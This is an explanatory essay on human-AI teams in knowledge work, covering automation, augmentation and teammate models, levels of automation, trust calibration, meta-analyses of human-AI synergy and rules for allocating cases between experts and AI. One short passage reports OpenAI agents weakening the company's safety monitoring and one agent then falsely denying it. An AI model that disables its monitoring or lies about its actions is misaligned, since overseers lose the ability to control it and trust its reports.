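# Human-AI teams in knowledge work: AI as a substitute, a tool and a teammate

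## Automation, augmentation and teamwork: what the three models mean

Knowledge work produces judgements, analyses, designs or texts, such as a diagnosis, a legal opinion or a decision on an insurance claim. Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to it in three ways. In automation, a machine performs a task with little or no further human involvement. In augmentation, a person continues to do the task, working closely with a machine. In the teammate model, an AI takes part in a group's problem solving by proposing, questioning, deciding or acting, rather than only answering requests.

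Raisch and Krakowski define automation and augmentation this way in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021). The idea of a machine teammate follows *Machines as teammates*, a 2020 research agenda by Seeber, Bittner and colleagues. In their sense, a machine teammate must take part in at least some of the steps by which a group solves a problem: defining it, finding its causes, proposing and weighing solutions, choosing one, planning, acting, and reviewing what happened.

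"Augmentation" means that a person works closely with a machine, and she can do better or worse than she did alone. Even a pair that improves on the person's performance may fall short of synergy, which means outperforming the better of the two working alone. Companies have noticed that "augmentation" sounds friendlier than "automation". Raisch and Krakowski cite Microsoft's chief executive, who promised intelligence that augments human abilities, and the head of IBM, who suggested renaming AI "augmented intelligence".

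### One claim, three arrangements

An assessor at an insurance company decides what to pay on claims for water damage. A homeowner reports a burst pipe and sends photographs and a builder's quote for €9,000.

If the insurer has automated settlement, the software starts when the claim arrives. It reads the policy, compares the quote with past repairs and pays €7,800 within minutes. The assessor never sees the file, although the software may have learned from her past decisions and she may audit a sample of other paid claims at the end of the month.

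With augmentation, the same claim goes to her, and she asks the software for an estimate, which again comes to €7,800. She sees from the photographs that the software has priced a parquet floor as laminate, so she settles the claim at €8,600.

Now suppose the insurer sends doubtful claims to a group: the assessor, a fraud investigator, a surveyor, and an AI that follows the file as it grows. Without being asked, the AI warns the group that an identical quote from the same builder supports four other claims this year. The investigator wants to refuse payment. The AI objects that all four houses are on a street where a water main burst, so it is not surprising that one builder used a standard quote. The surveyor inspects the floor, and the group agrees to pay.

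| | Automation | Augmentation | Teammate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | An event, such as an incoming claim | The person | Any member, including the AI |
| Who does it? | The machine | Person and machine, on the same claim | The members, who divide it among themselves |
| Who decides? | The machine, within limits that people set beforehand | The person | The group, by whatever rule it has; it may leave some decisions to the AI |
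| Who answers for the result? | The organisation that installed the machine | The person, and the organisation behind her | The human members and the organisation, often with no clear split |

The AI in the group differs from the AI in the queue mainly by taking initiative, and it doesn't need any power to decide. In an invented example from Seeber and colleagues, a technician on a hurricane team wants to send a repair robot to a cracking bridge. The AI objects that a clinic with 30 critical patients needs the robot first, and the human boss, who still makes the decision, finds a way to do both repairs.

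A machine must do more to be a member of a group than to give advice. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, list three requirements for coordination. Members must be reliable and able to predict one another, they must share knowledge of what has happened and what is happening, and they must be able to redirect or help each other. A tool that an assessor queries must also be reliable, but it doesn't need to predict what she will do next.

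People are responsible for the decision in all three models, because an insurer cannot discipline a program and a homeowner cannot sue one, but the models differ in which people are responsible. Automation moves responsibility away from the assessor and towards whoever chose the system and set its limits. Augmentation leaves it with the assessor, even when she has two minutes per claim and the software's figure is already on the screen. In a team, responsibility is easy to lose track of, since the decisive argument may have come from the AI, which cannot be held accountable for it.

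### Tasks, processes and jobs

A task is a single piece of work with its own output, such as estimating the cost of a new floor. A process is the chain of tasks that turns a request into a result, here from the homeowner's first call to the payment, and it usually involves several people. A job is the set of tasks that one person does, often for several processes. The assessor's job includes reading policies, estimating costs, looking for fraud, arguing with builders, and calming homeowners whose kitchens have flooded.

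Which model applies can depend on whether one looks at a single task or a whole job. If software takes over all the reading of policies from a claims assessor, that task is automated. But the assessor keeps the rest of her job, has more time for it, and works with the software's extracts in front of her, so her job is augmented. Two observers of the same office may therefore describe it differently, one reporting that AI automates claims handling and the other that it augments assessors.

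In 1957, the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs (*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, 1960). To compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours calculating to make their measures comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. A machine that automated the calculating would have augmented the scientist. Licklider's record was informal and covered only himself, and he called it inadequate, but the proportion will seem plausible to most people who have prepared a data set.

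Automating a task does not always improve the job it was part of. Licklider also described control systems in which people mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". An assessor who only retypes illegible invoices for the software is in that position. She works closely with a machine all day, but the software now determines what she does.

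Raisch and Krakowski point out that the choice between automation and augmentation is clear-cut only for one task at one moment. They argue that over longer periods and across linked tasks, each tends to lead to the other.

### Origins, 1951 to 1962

Research on how to divide work between people and machines began with air traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report by ten psychologists, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Behind any decision to build equipment, they wrote, lies the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" Their answer included eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint:

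| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising | storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many things at once |
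| judgement | |

Read literally, the list is a rule for automation, under which a designer gives each function to whichever side performs it better. It does not cover how the two sides should work together, or what to do when both perform a task equally well or neither performs it well. Later critics went further and attacked what they called the "substitution myth". The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They argued that bringing in a machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They wanted designers to ask how automated systems could become "team players" rather than who does what, which is close to the teammate model.

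De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that predicts which functions end up with machines. They think it captures the main regularity, that people automate where the machine is better. The critics mostly have in mind engineers who use it as a recipe for design. Both sides can be right, since a rule may describe where automation happens and still be a poor guide to designing the work that remains. The 1951 report was more careful than many of its users. It warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. It also held that people are very poor monitors of machines, though its foreword flagged this view as open to dispute. The point about monitoring matters wherever a person's main duty is to watch an AI work.

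Licklider wanted a closer partnership. In "symbiosis" people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Computers of the time could solve a problem only after someone had formulated it completely. Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems too, through fast trial and error, so that one could think with a computer as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". This division of labour is that of augmentation, with the person firmly in charge, even though the computer sounds like a teammate. He expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He estimated that it would last perhaps 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

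Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) named the idea augmentation and broadened it to mean increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. In his example, an architect working at a large screen lays out a building on a hillside and makes every design choice, while a computer "clerk" redraws the view, fetches catalogue data, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

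Engelbart defined augmentation by its result, so software that makes an assessor's decisions worse does not augment her. Under Raisch and Krakowski's definition it still does, though with a bad result. The newer usage is more convenient for experiments, because researchers can set up the arrangement of person and software first and then measure the results. But it makes it easy to overlook how much depends on things other than the software. Engelbart counted four means of augmentation: artifacts (including the computer), language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the trained person together with all four, so the same software could help one office and do little for another that had kept its old way of working.

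### Levels of automation

People and machines can divide a task in many ways, from fully manual to fully automated. The best-known ranking of these arrangements is a ten-step scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on operating underwater vehicles remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000, and the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) presents the revised version.

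At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upward it acts without asking. At level 7 it then informs the person, at level 8 it does so only on request, at level 9 it does so only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

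Levels 2 to 4 are clearly augmentation and levels 7 to 10 are clearly automation, but levels 5 and 6 are harder to classify. An assessor who approves 300 proposed settlements a day can reject any of them but has little time to consider each one. Endsley and Kiris (1995), whose five-level scale is summarised by the research organisation MITRE, count the system as the decision-maker in such cases, where it proposes and the human concurs.

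A single number per system also hides differences between the parts of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a piece of work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Software might collect every document on an insurance claim unaided, estimate the damage, and leave the offer to the assessor. The line between analysis and decision matters because, according to the textbook, a decision always contains assumptions about costs and values. Estimating the damage at about €8,600 is analysis, but whether to offer that sum at once or contest the claim depends on how much the insurer minds a lawsuit or an angry customer. Software that makes the offer has assumptions about this built in, even if nobody chose them.

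The teammate model fits poorly on either scale because both describe how one person and one machine divide up a decision. Neither has a level for a machine that objects to someone else's proposal.

### Overreliance, underreliance and calibration

People who are free to accept or reject a machine's advice can make two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call the corresponding failures misuse and disuse. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree, as when an assessor moves her estimate halfway toward the software's.

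Seeber and colleagues cite examples of people relying on AI too little and too much. Expert polygraph examiners who worked with an AI became no better at detecting lies. Because the AI challenged their decisions, they felt their competence was under threat and disregarded correct recommendations. Children who talked with a small humanoid robot adopted its opinions in place of their own judgement.

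Much of this literature is about trust. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, argues that a driver's trust should match what the car can do. Researchers call this "trust calibration". A driver who trusts the car too little keeps the wheel when the car would drive more safely, and one who trusts it too much endangers everyone nearby.

In the stricter sense of calibration, a forecaster is calibrated if statements made with 80% confidence turn out true 80% of the time. Suppose the claims software is calibrated and attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 proposed settlements. About 80 will be right. If the assessor accepts all of them, she overrelies on the software in about 20 claims, and if she rejects all of them, she underrelies on it in about 80. She can estimate from the confidence figure how many settlements are wrong, but not which ones. To find those,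 she needs information the software lacks or has missed, such as the parquet floor.

Accepting every proposal could still be her best policy if she would get 30 wrong on her own and cannot tell good proposals from bad. The number of times people followed wrong advice is therefore weak evidence that they trusted the machine too much. One also needs to know how well they would have done without it and whether they had any way to spot the errors.

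### What AI can do in late 2026

Most of these frameworks assume much weaker machines than those of December 2026. The Fitts list assigned judgement and inductive reasoning to humans. Licklider's example of machine reasoning was a program that proved geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students. Seeber and colleagues still treated the machine teammate as hypothetical.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s (computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to a day, and it got the right final answer on 49. AI agents,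 which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI agents do not reliably stay within their instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

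## Measuring whether people and AI do better together

An insurer can use old claims to test whether its assessors should use claims software. It picks 300 claims for which it now knows the right settlement. One group of assessors settles them unaided, the software settles them on its own, and a second group of assessors settles them with the software's estimate in view. Researchers call these the human-alone, AI-alone and combined arms of an experiment.

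Most studies don't test the AI alone. Suppose the assessors get 70% of the claims right unaided and 80% with software. If the software alone gets 75%, the assessors and the software do better together than either does separately. If it gets 85%, the assessors are replacing some of its correct answers with wrong ones, and the insurer would have had fewer errors using the software alone. The assessors improve by ten points in both cases, so a study that only compares their results with and without the software can't show which case applies.

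*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines synergy as a person and an AI together scoring higher than either does alone. A study that doesn't measure the AI alone can test only whether the pair outscores the person.

Sometimes only the comparison with the human alone matters. If the law requires a human decision, the insurer cannot use the software alone, so it only needs to know whether the software helps. A person may also be worth keeping because she catches a few very expensive errors, even if she performs worse on average. But a gain over the human alone is poor evidence of collaboration, since an assessor who copies every figure from a better machine will also show one.

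### Hedges' g, with a worked example

Experiments measure performance in percentages, minutes, or marks out of seven. To pool them, researchers divide each difference by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average. The usual version is Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average score of people with AI, M₂ is the average score of the baseline, and s is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups. J corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect in small samples and equals 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Where a lower score is better, as with time or errors, researchers flip the sign, so a positive g always means people with AI did better than the baseline.

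*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested how well paid online workers could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each worker judged 30 reviews. The "AI" was a mock-up that gave the right answer on 22 of them (73%), although the researchers told workers it was 90% accurate. Unaided workers scored 55%. Workers with the AI scored 69%, but that figure appears to come from a group who also saw warnings about the kinds of review the AI often got wrong.

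The confidence interval for that difference runs from 6 to 22 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. With about 22 people in each group, J is 0.98.

- Against the human alone: g = 0.98 × (69 − 55) / 11 ≈ 1.25
- Against the AI alone: g = 0.98 × (69 − 73) / 11 ≈ −0.36

So the same 69% is a very large gain on one comparison and a loss on the other. The second figure is also slightly uncertain, because the mock AI made the same number of errors for everyone and so had no spread of its own. Pooling that zero spread with the workers' 11 points would lower s to about 8 and change g to about −0.5.

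The researchers used the same design with bird photographs, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81%, and people with the AI and its warnings scored 90%, which is synergy. On satellite images, where people alone scored around 90%, the AI did not significantly change their overall accuracy.

### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind. They searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126, and kept the 74 that reported all three arms and enough statistics. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effects. Most of the AI was not generative, and in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

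People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called this the team's most surprising finding.

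Always giving the task to the AI would not have beaten the pairs on average, so the second result does not mean that the AI should have worked alone. Across all the experiments, including those where the AI was weaker than the human, the pairs scored g = 0.30 relative to the AI alone, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Picking whichever of the two was better alone in each experiment would have beaten the pairs, but an employer can only do that after testing both.

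Picking the better performer after seeing the results also inflates the baseline slightly, because luck helps determine which average is higher. With 25 participants in each arm and two equally good performers, the winner's score will be too high by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This may account for some of the −0.23, but probably not much, because the person's and the AI's scores were often far apart.

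The averages hide large differences between kinds of experiment. A feature that goes with larger or smaller effects is called a moderator, and two of them stood out:

| Experiments | Effects | g against the human alone | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
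| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The pattern for relative strength is partly arithmetic. If a pair scores somewhere between the person alone and the AI alone, and the AI is the stronger of the two, the pair must do better than the person and worse than the AI. When the person was stronger, a pair scoring in between would have done worse than the person alone, but these pairs did better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

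In decision tasks, participants chose among set options or gave a number, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. The authors suggest that creation suits a partnership because it combines parts that need an idea with routine filling-in, which AI can do at least as well as people. The evidence for this was thin, because the interval for creation tasks ran from −0.09 to 0.48 and so included zero, although the difference from decision tasks was significant. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, later pooled 21 comparisons of creative work and found that people with generative AI did somewhat better than people without it (g = 0.27). That analysis has no AI-alone baseline, so it doesn't show whether there is synergy in creative work.

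Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference, and neither did showing them its confidence, though both are popular design features. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one, the AI classified the images on which it was predicted to beat a person, and people classified the rest. The combination was 84% accurate, against 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results scored slightly lower than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.5 against 5.8 out of 7).

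The average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023, though the 2023 figure was not significantly different from zero.

### Generative AI: the October 2026 analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, *AutoAnalysis* (2026). It covers only generative AI, and AI agents do most of the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screens titles and abstracts, GPT-6 Astra reads the papers and extracts the numbers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audits samples of their work. The system looks for more papers among those that each qualifying paper cites and those that cite it, and it repeats the search on a schedule. By October 26, 2026, it had gone through 15,495 records from this citation search and accepted 420 papers, with 1,955 effects.

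People with generative AI did better than people alone, at g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, at g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Hardly any of the papers were in the 2024 analysis, so this is close to an independent replication with a different kind of AI. The interval for the loss overlaps with the one from 2024, so it would be rash to conclude that the losses have grown. But the upward trend from 2020 to 2023 has not led to synergy on average.

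This time the researchers did not require an AI-alone arm, and most experiments had none. The 0.53 is based on 451 experiments, but only 54 of them, with 171 effects, allow the comparison behind the −0.35. More than 90% of the effects therefore cannot show synergy, whatever their size.

People also gained much more from AI when it was better than they were (p = 0.007), as one would expect if they often adopt its answers. The AI's lead was concentrated in decision tasks, while on creation tasks people and AI performed about equally well alone. This may explain the earlier contrast between the two kinds of task more simply than anything special about creative work, because listening to the weaker member does less harm to a pair's performance when neither is far ahead.

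Division of labour now looks more promising. When people and AI handled different parts of the task, their combined performance was better relative both to the human alone (p = 0.005) and to the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). Of these features of the working arrangement, only this one was associated with better results on both measures, and an employer can change it without waiting for a better model.

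Explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone (p = 0.002), whereas in 2024 they had made no difference. The explanations in the newer experiments may be better, since language models can write out arguments for their answers. But a persuasive argument will raise people's scores whenever the AI is usually right, even if it doesn't help them notice when the AI is wrong. The researchers report no matching improvement over the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

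Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less than other participants (p < 0.001). They may have less reason to consider the AI's answers carefully, in which case the pooled figure understates what professionals gain. This is a guess, because the 2024 analysis found almost no difference between the groups.

### How firm is the loss?

The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. I², the share of the variation between results that chance in sampling participants cannot explain, was 93% for the gain over the human alone and 94% for the comparison with the better of the two. In the 2024 data, the pair beat both the person and the AI in 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks, or 44%. Synergy is therefore common even on decision tasks, where the average is a loss.

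The average of −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, so a few outliers can move it. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged eight, and without them the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. Researchers who test the AI alone may also differ from those who don't, for example by choosing tasks that an AI can do from start to finish. Publication bias is a less likely explanation for the loss, since journals that prefer positive results would push the average up. This bias may well have inflated the gain over the human alone, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which is a typical sign of it.

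The moderators are weaker evidence than the averages. The researchers tested each one separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If they had tested ten features that make no difference, they would still have had about a 27% chance of finding at least one p-value as low as the 0.031 for division of labour. The features also tend to occur together. Experiments that split the work between person and machine probably use tasks that are easy to split, so the tasks may explain the better results. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and want controlled experiments, which seems right.

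Extraction by AI agents is a smaller worry. The auditing agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers, though that result is still compatible with errors in up to one paper in ten. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. Random slips in copying numbers would mostly make the averages less precise. A systematic mistake, such as overlooking a certain kind of study, would be more serious, and both checks are too small to rule it out.

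Scoring the AI alone is a harder problem. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports substantial synergy in an experiment described in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Participants answered three multiple-choice questions unaided, then nine more while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. They put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 71%, and people working with it scored higher.

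That 71% matches what GPT-4o scored when Chang and colleagues made it reply with a single letter, leaving it no room to work through the problem. They also let it answer freely, as a chatbot normally would:

| Accuracy with GPT-4o | Person alone | AI alone, one letter | AI alone, free answer | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| High school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
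| College maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |

Over all 396 questions, GPT-4o averages about 87% when it answers freely, and people who used it averaged about 78%. The pair shows synergy when compared with GPT-4o's one-letter score, but it did clearly worse than GPT-4o answering freely. The pair scored higher than the freely answering AI only in moral scenarios, and that difference was not significant.

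Riedl and Weidmann have other evidence, such as people improving even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. But if the one-letter scores also decided which questions counted as unsolvable, GPT-4o could have solved some of them by reasoning before it answered. Their case is stronger for Llama, which averages about 64% with free answers. People in that group averaged about 61% alone, and people working with Llama reached about 69%. That fits the rule that pairs do best when the AI is not far ahead of the person.

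The same weakness could affect any of the 54 experiments. A carelessly prompted AI does worse alone than it could, which makes the pair look better by comparison, so the true loss may be larger than −0.35. An experiment can also understate how well the pair would do. Office workers would paste a question into the chat, but Chang and colleagues prevented this, and participants who retyped the question sometimes left things out.

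The experiments mostly test older AI models. The October 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, and Riedl and Weidmann were still using GPT-4o data in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which extracted the numbers for the analysis, is far more capable than the models in most of the experiments. A stronger AI raises the AI-alone score directly, but it raises the pair's score only as far as people make use of it. On tasks where AI already outperforms people, a stronger AI will therefore probably put the pair further ahead of the human alone but further behind the AI alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) found signs of this pattern, which they call a "dominance trap", in seven clinical case studies. People corrected fewer of the AI's errors when it was far ahead of them.

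An employer therefore can't rely on the pooled figures, or on a test it ran two models ago. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and she recommends randomised trials of all three arrangements. The AI-alone arm is the cheapest for the insurer, which can run each new model on the same 300 claims without taking up its assessors' time.

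## Choosing for each case between AI alone, expert alone and expert with advice

An insurer that has tested all three arrangements on its 300 old claims can choose among them for each new claim. If its software is right 90% of the time about burst pipes but only half the time about subsidence, the insurer could let the software settle pipe claims alone, leave subsidence to the assessor, and give her the software's advice on claims where its accuracy falls in between. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, worked out where the boundaries between the three arrangements should lie.

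### A rule with two thresholds

The rule needs four numbers for each kind of case:

- h, the expert's accuracy when she works alone
- a, the AI's accuracy when it works alone
- c, the share of her errors that she corrects when the AI's advice is right
- w, the share of her correct judgements that she gives up when the advice is wrong

An expert with a low c underrelies on the AI, and one with a high w overrelies on it. Her accuracy with advice is

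a[h + c(1 − h)] + (1 − a)[h − wh]

The part multiplied by a covers the cases where the AI is right. In these, the expert gets right every case she would have got right alone, plus a share c of the rest. The part multiplied by 1 − a covers the cases where the AI is wrong. In these, she gets wrong a share w of the cases she would have got right alone.

Compared with working alone, the expert gains ac(1 − h) from good advice and loses (1 − a)wh to bad advice, so advice is worth having if the gain is larger. Compared with the AI alone, she does better where she rightly stands by her own judgement, in (1 − a)h(1 − w) of all cases, and worse where she wrongly stands by it, in a(1 − h)(1 − c). If the second share is larger, the AI should decide alone.

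Both comparisons become simpler when accuracy is written as odds. An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, because it gives four right answers for every wrong one. Let R be the AI's odds of being right divided by the expert's:

R = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

- Advice beats the expert alone when R is greater than w/c.
- The AI alone beats advice when R is greater than (1 − w)/(1 − c).

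Suppose the assessor gets 70% of claims right unaided, corrects 60% of her errors when the software is right, and gives up 30% of her correct judgements when the software is wrong. The thresholds are then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

| AI's accuracy | R | Expert alone | Expert with advice | AI alone | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 70% | 68.5% | 50% | Expert alone |
| 70% | 1.00 | 70% | 76.3% | 70% | Advice |
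| 80% | 1.71 | 70% | 80.2% | 80% | Advice, barely |
| 90% | 3.86 | 70% | 84.1% | 90% | AI alone |

Giving this assessor the software's advice is the best option when the software's accuracy is between about 54% and 80%. The benefit is largest when she and the software are equally accurate, and it falls to about zero at either end of that range. At 80%, the insurer would be paying her to look at every claim to gain one extra correct settlement in 500.

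Expert with advice can be the best arrangement only if c is greater than w, that is, if right advice persuades her more often than wrong advice does. If both persuaded her equally often, both thresholds would equal 1, and either the AI or the expert, whichever was better alone, would always do at least as well as the expert with advice.

The rule counts only accuracy, but an assessor who skips one claim can spend the time on another. If her time is worth five percentage points of accuracy elsewhere, the software should work alone once its accuracy reaches 72%, rather than 80%. Fügener and colleagues modelled people who struggle with much the same tasks as the AI, and almost every task went to the AI alone when a person's freed time was worth ten points.

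### Two kinds of complementarity

The rule distinguishes two ways in which people and AI can complement each other. In between-task complementarity, people and AI are each better on different cases, so dividing the cases between them improves results. R is far above 1 for some cases and far below 1 for others, and few cases fall between the thresholds. In within-task complementarity, the person adopts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice on a single case. A high c and a low w move the thresholds apart, so more cases fall between them. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reviews the parallel terms in computer science, across-instance and within-instance complementarity.

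An employer can exploit between-task complementarity through selective automation, in which the AI decides some cases alone and people decide the rest, with no interaction between them. If the software is right on 50% of claims in one third of the insurer's caseload, 80% in another third and 90% in the last, selective automation without advice settles 80.0% of all claims correctly. Giving the assessor advice on the middle third raises this to 80.1%, while giving her advice on every claim yields only 77.6%. Advice would matter more if she and the software were equally good at judging many of the claims.

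### When expert and AI make the same mistakes

The formula assumes independence, meaning that on cases of a given kind, the AI is equally likely to be right whether the expert would be right or wrong. This assumption may well be false, because experts and AI often learn from the same evidence.

If the software is right on 80% of claims and the assessor on 70%, her accuracy with advice depends on how their errors overlap, even when her c and w stay the same. If their errors are independent, she is right on 80.2% of claims with advice. If they never err on the same claim, the software is right on every claim she would get wrong, and her accuracy with advice is 82%. If all the software's errors fall on claims she would also get wrong, it can correct her on only 10% of claims, and her accuracy with advice is 76%, below the software's 80% alone. An insurer therefore has to compare the software's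 and the assessor's results claim by claim before it trusts the thresholds.

Shared evidence also causes trouble when people don't notice that it is shared. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both are based on the same facts. Suppose the assessor thinks a builder's quote looks fair, and the software, which has read the same quote, agrees. She takes this as confirmation and so counts the same evidence twice.

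In their model, the outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps. When the overlap is medium, a weak AI's advice makes people perform worse, so the employer should withhold it until the AI improves. When the overlap is large, giving the person advice is never the best option, and as the AI improves, the employer should switch straight from the person alone to the AI alone. At every level of overlap, a good enough AI does best alone unless people get better at using it. This result is theoretical and depends on people continuing to count evidence twice.

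### A simulation with 100 images

Fügener and colleagues tested their rule on data from an August 2019 experiment with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants, none of them experts, sorted 100 photographs into ten classes, such as breeds of dog. One group of 146 people worked alone, and 160 others saw the answers of an image-recognition system that classified 77 of the 100 correctly. People working alone were right about 68% of the time, and people with advice about 80%.

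The researchers then simulated an organisation with as many workers as images. The organisation could assign one worker to each image, or leave some images to the AI and assign several workers to others. It decided based on how certain the AI was about each image, using straight lines fitted to the experiment's results to predict how well people would do.

In the best allocation, the AI handled the 64 easiest images alone, and one person with advice handled each of the next 16. The other 84 people worked on the 20 hardest images without the AI, about four per image, because advice on such images is mostly misleading. On an image where the AI is only 30% certain, the fitted lines predict accuracy of 46% for one person with advice, 53% for one person alone and 68% for four people together.

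This allocation was about 88% accurate, a gain of 19.5 points over giving each image to one unaided person. Using the AI for everything would have gained 8.9 points, and giving everyone advice would have gained 11.7. Fügener and colleagues split the gain into what comes from the AI replacing people, from advice, and from moving the freed workers to harder images. They repeated the analysis on parts of the data where complementarity was low or high:

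| Data | Total gain (points) | Substitution | Advice | Reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.5 | 16.9 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.1 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| High between-task complementarity | 24.0 | 22.9 | −2.2 | 3.3 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 17.5 | 15.2 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| High within-task complementarity | 18.6 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

Most of the gain came from substitution, and the contribution of advice was slightly negative. This can happen because the allocation relies on predictions, and the fitted lines probably assigned advised workers some images that the AI or an unadvised worker would have classified better. But advice supplied most of the gain where the same images were hard for both people and the AI. There, assigning each image to one or the other helps little, and the only way to benefit from both is to use them on the same image.

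A third group of 152 people also saw how certain the AI was. They followed wrong advice less often but also followed right advice slightly less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. Most of the gain in this experiment came from using the AI's certainty to decide who should handle each image.

### Who should sort the cases?

People can be poor judges of which cases to hand to an AI, even when they can see each case. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found that people who could delegate images to an AI misjudged how difficult the hard images were and kept ones they should have delegated, even when they tried to delegate well.

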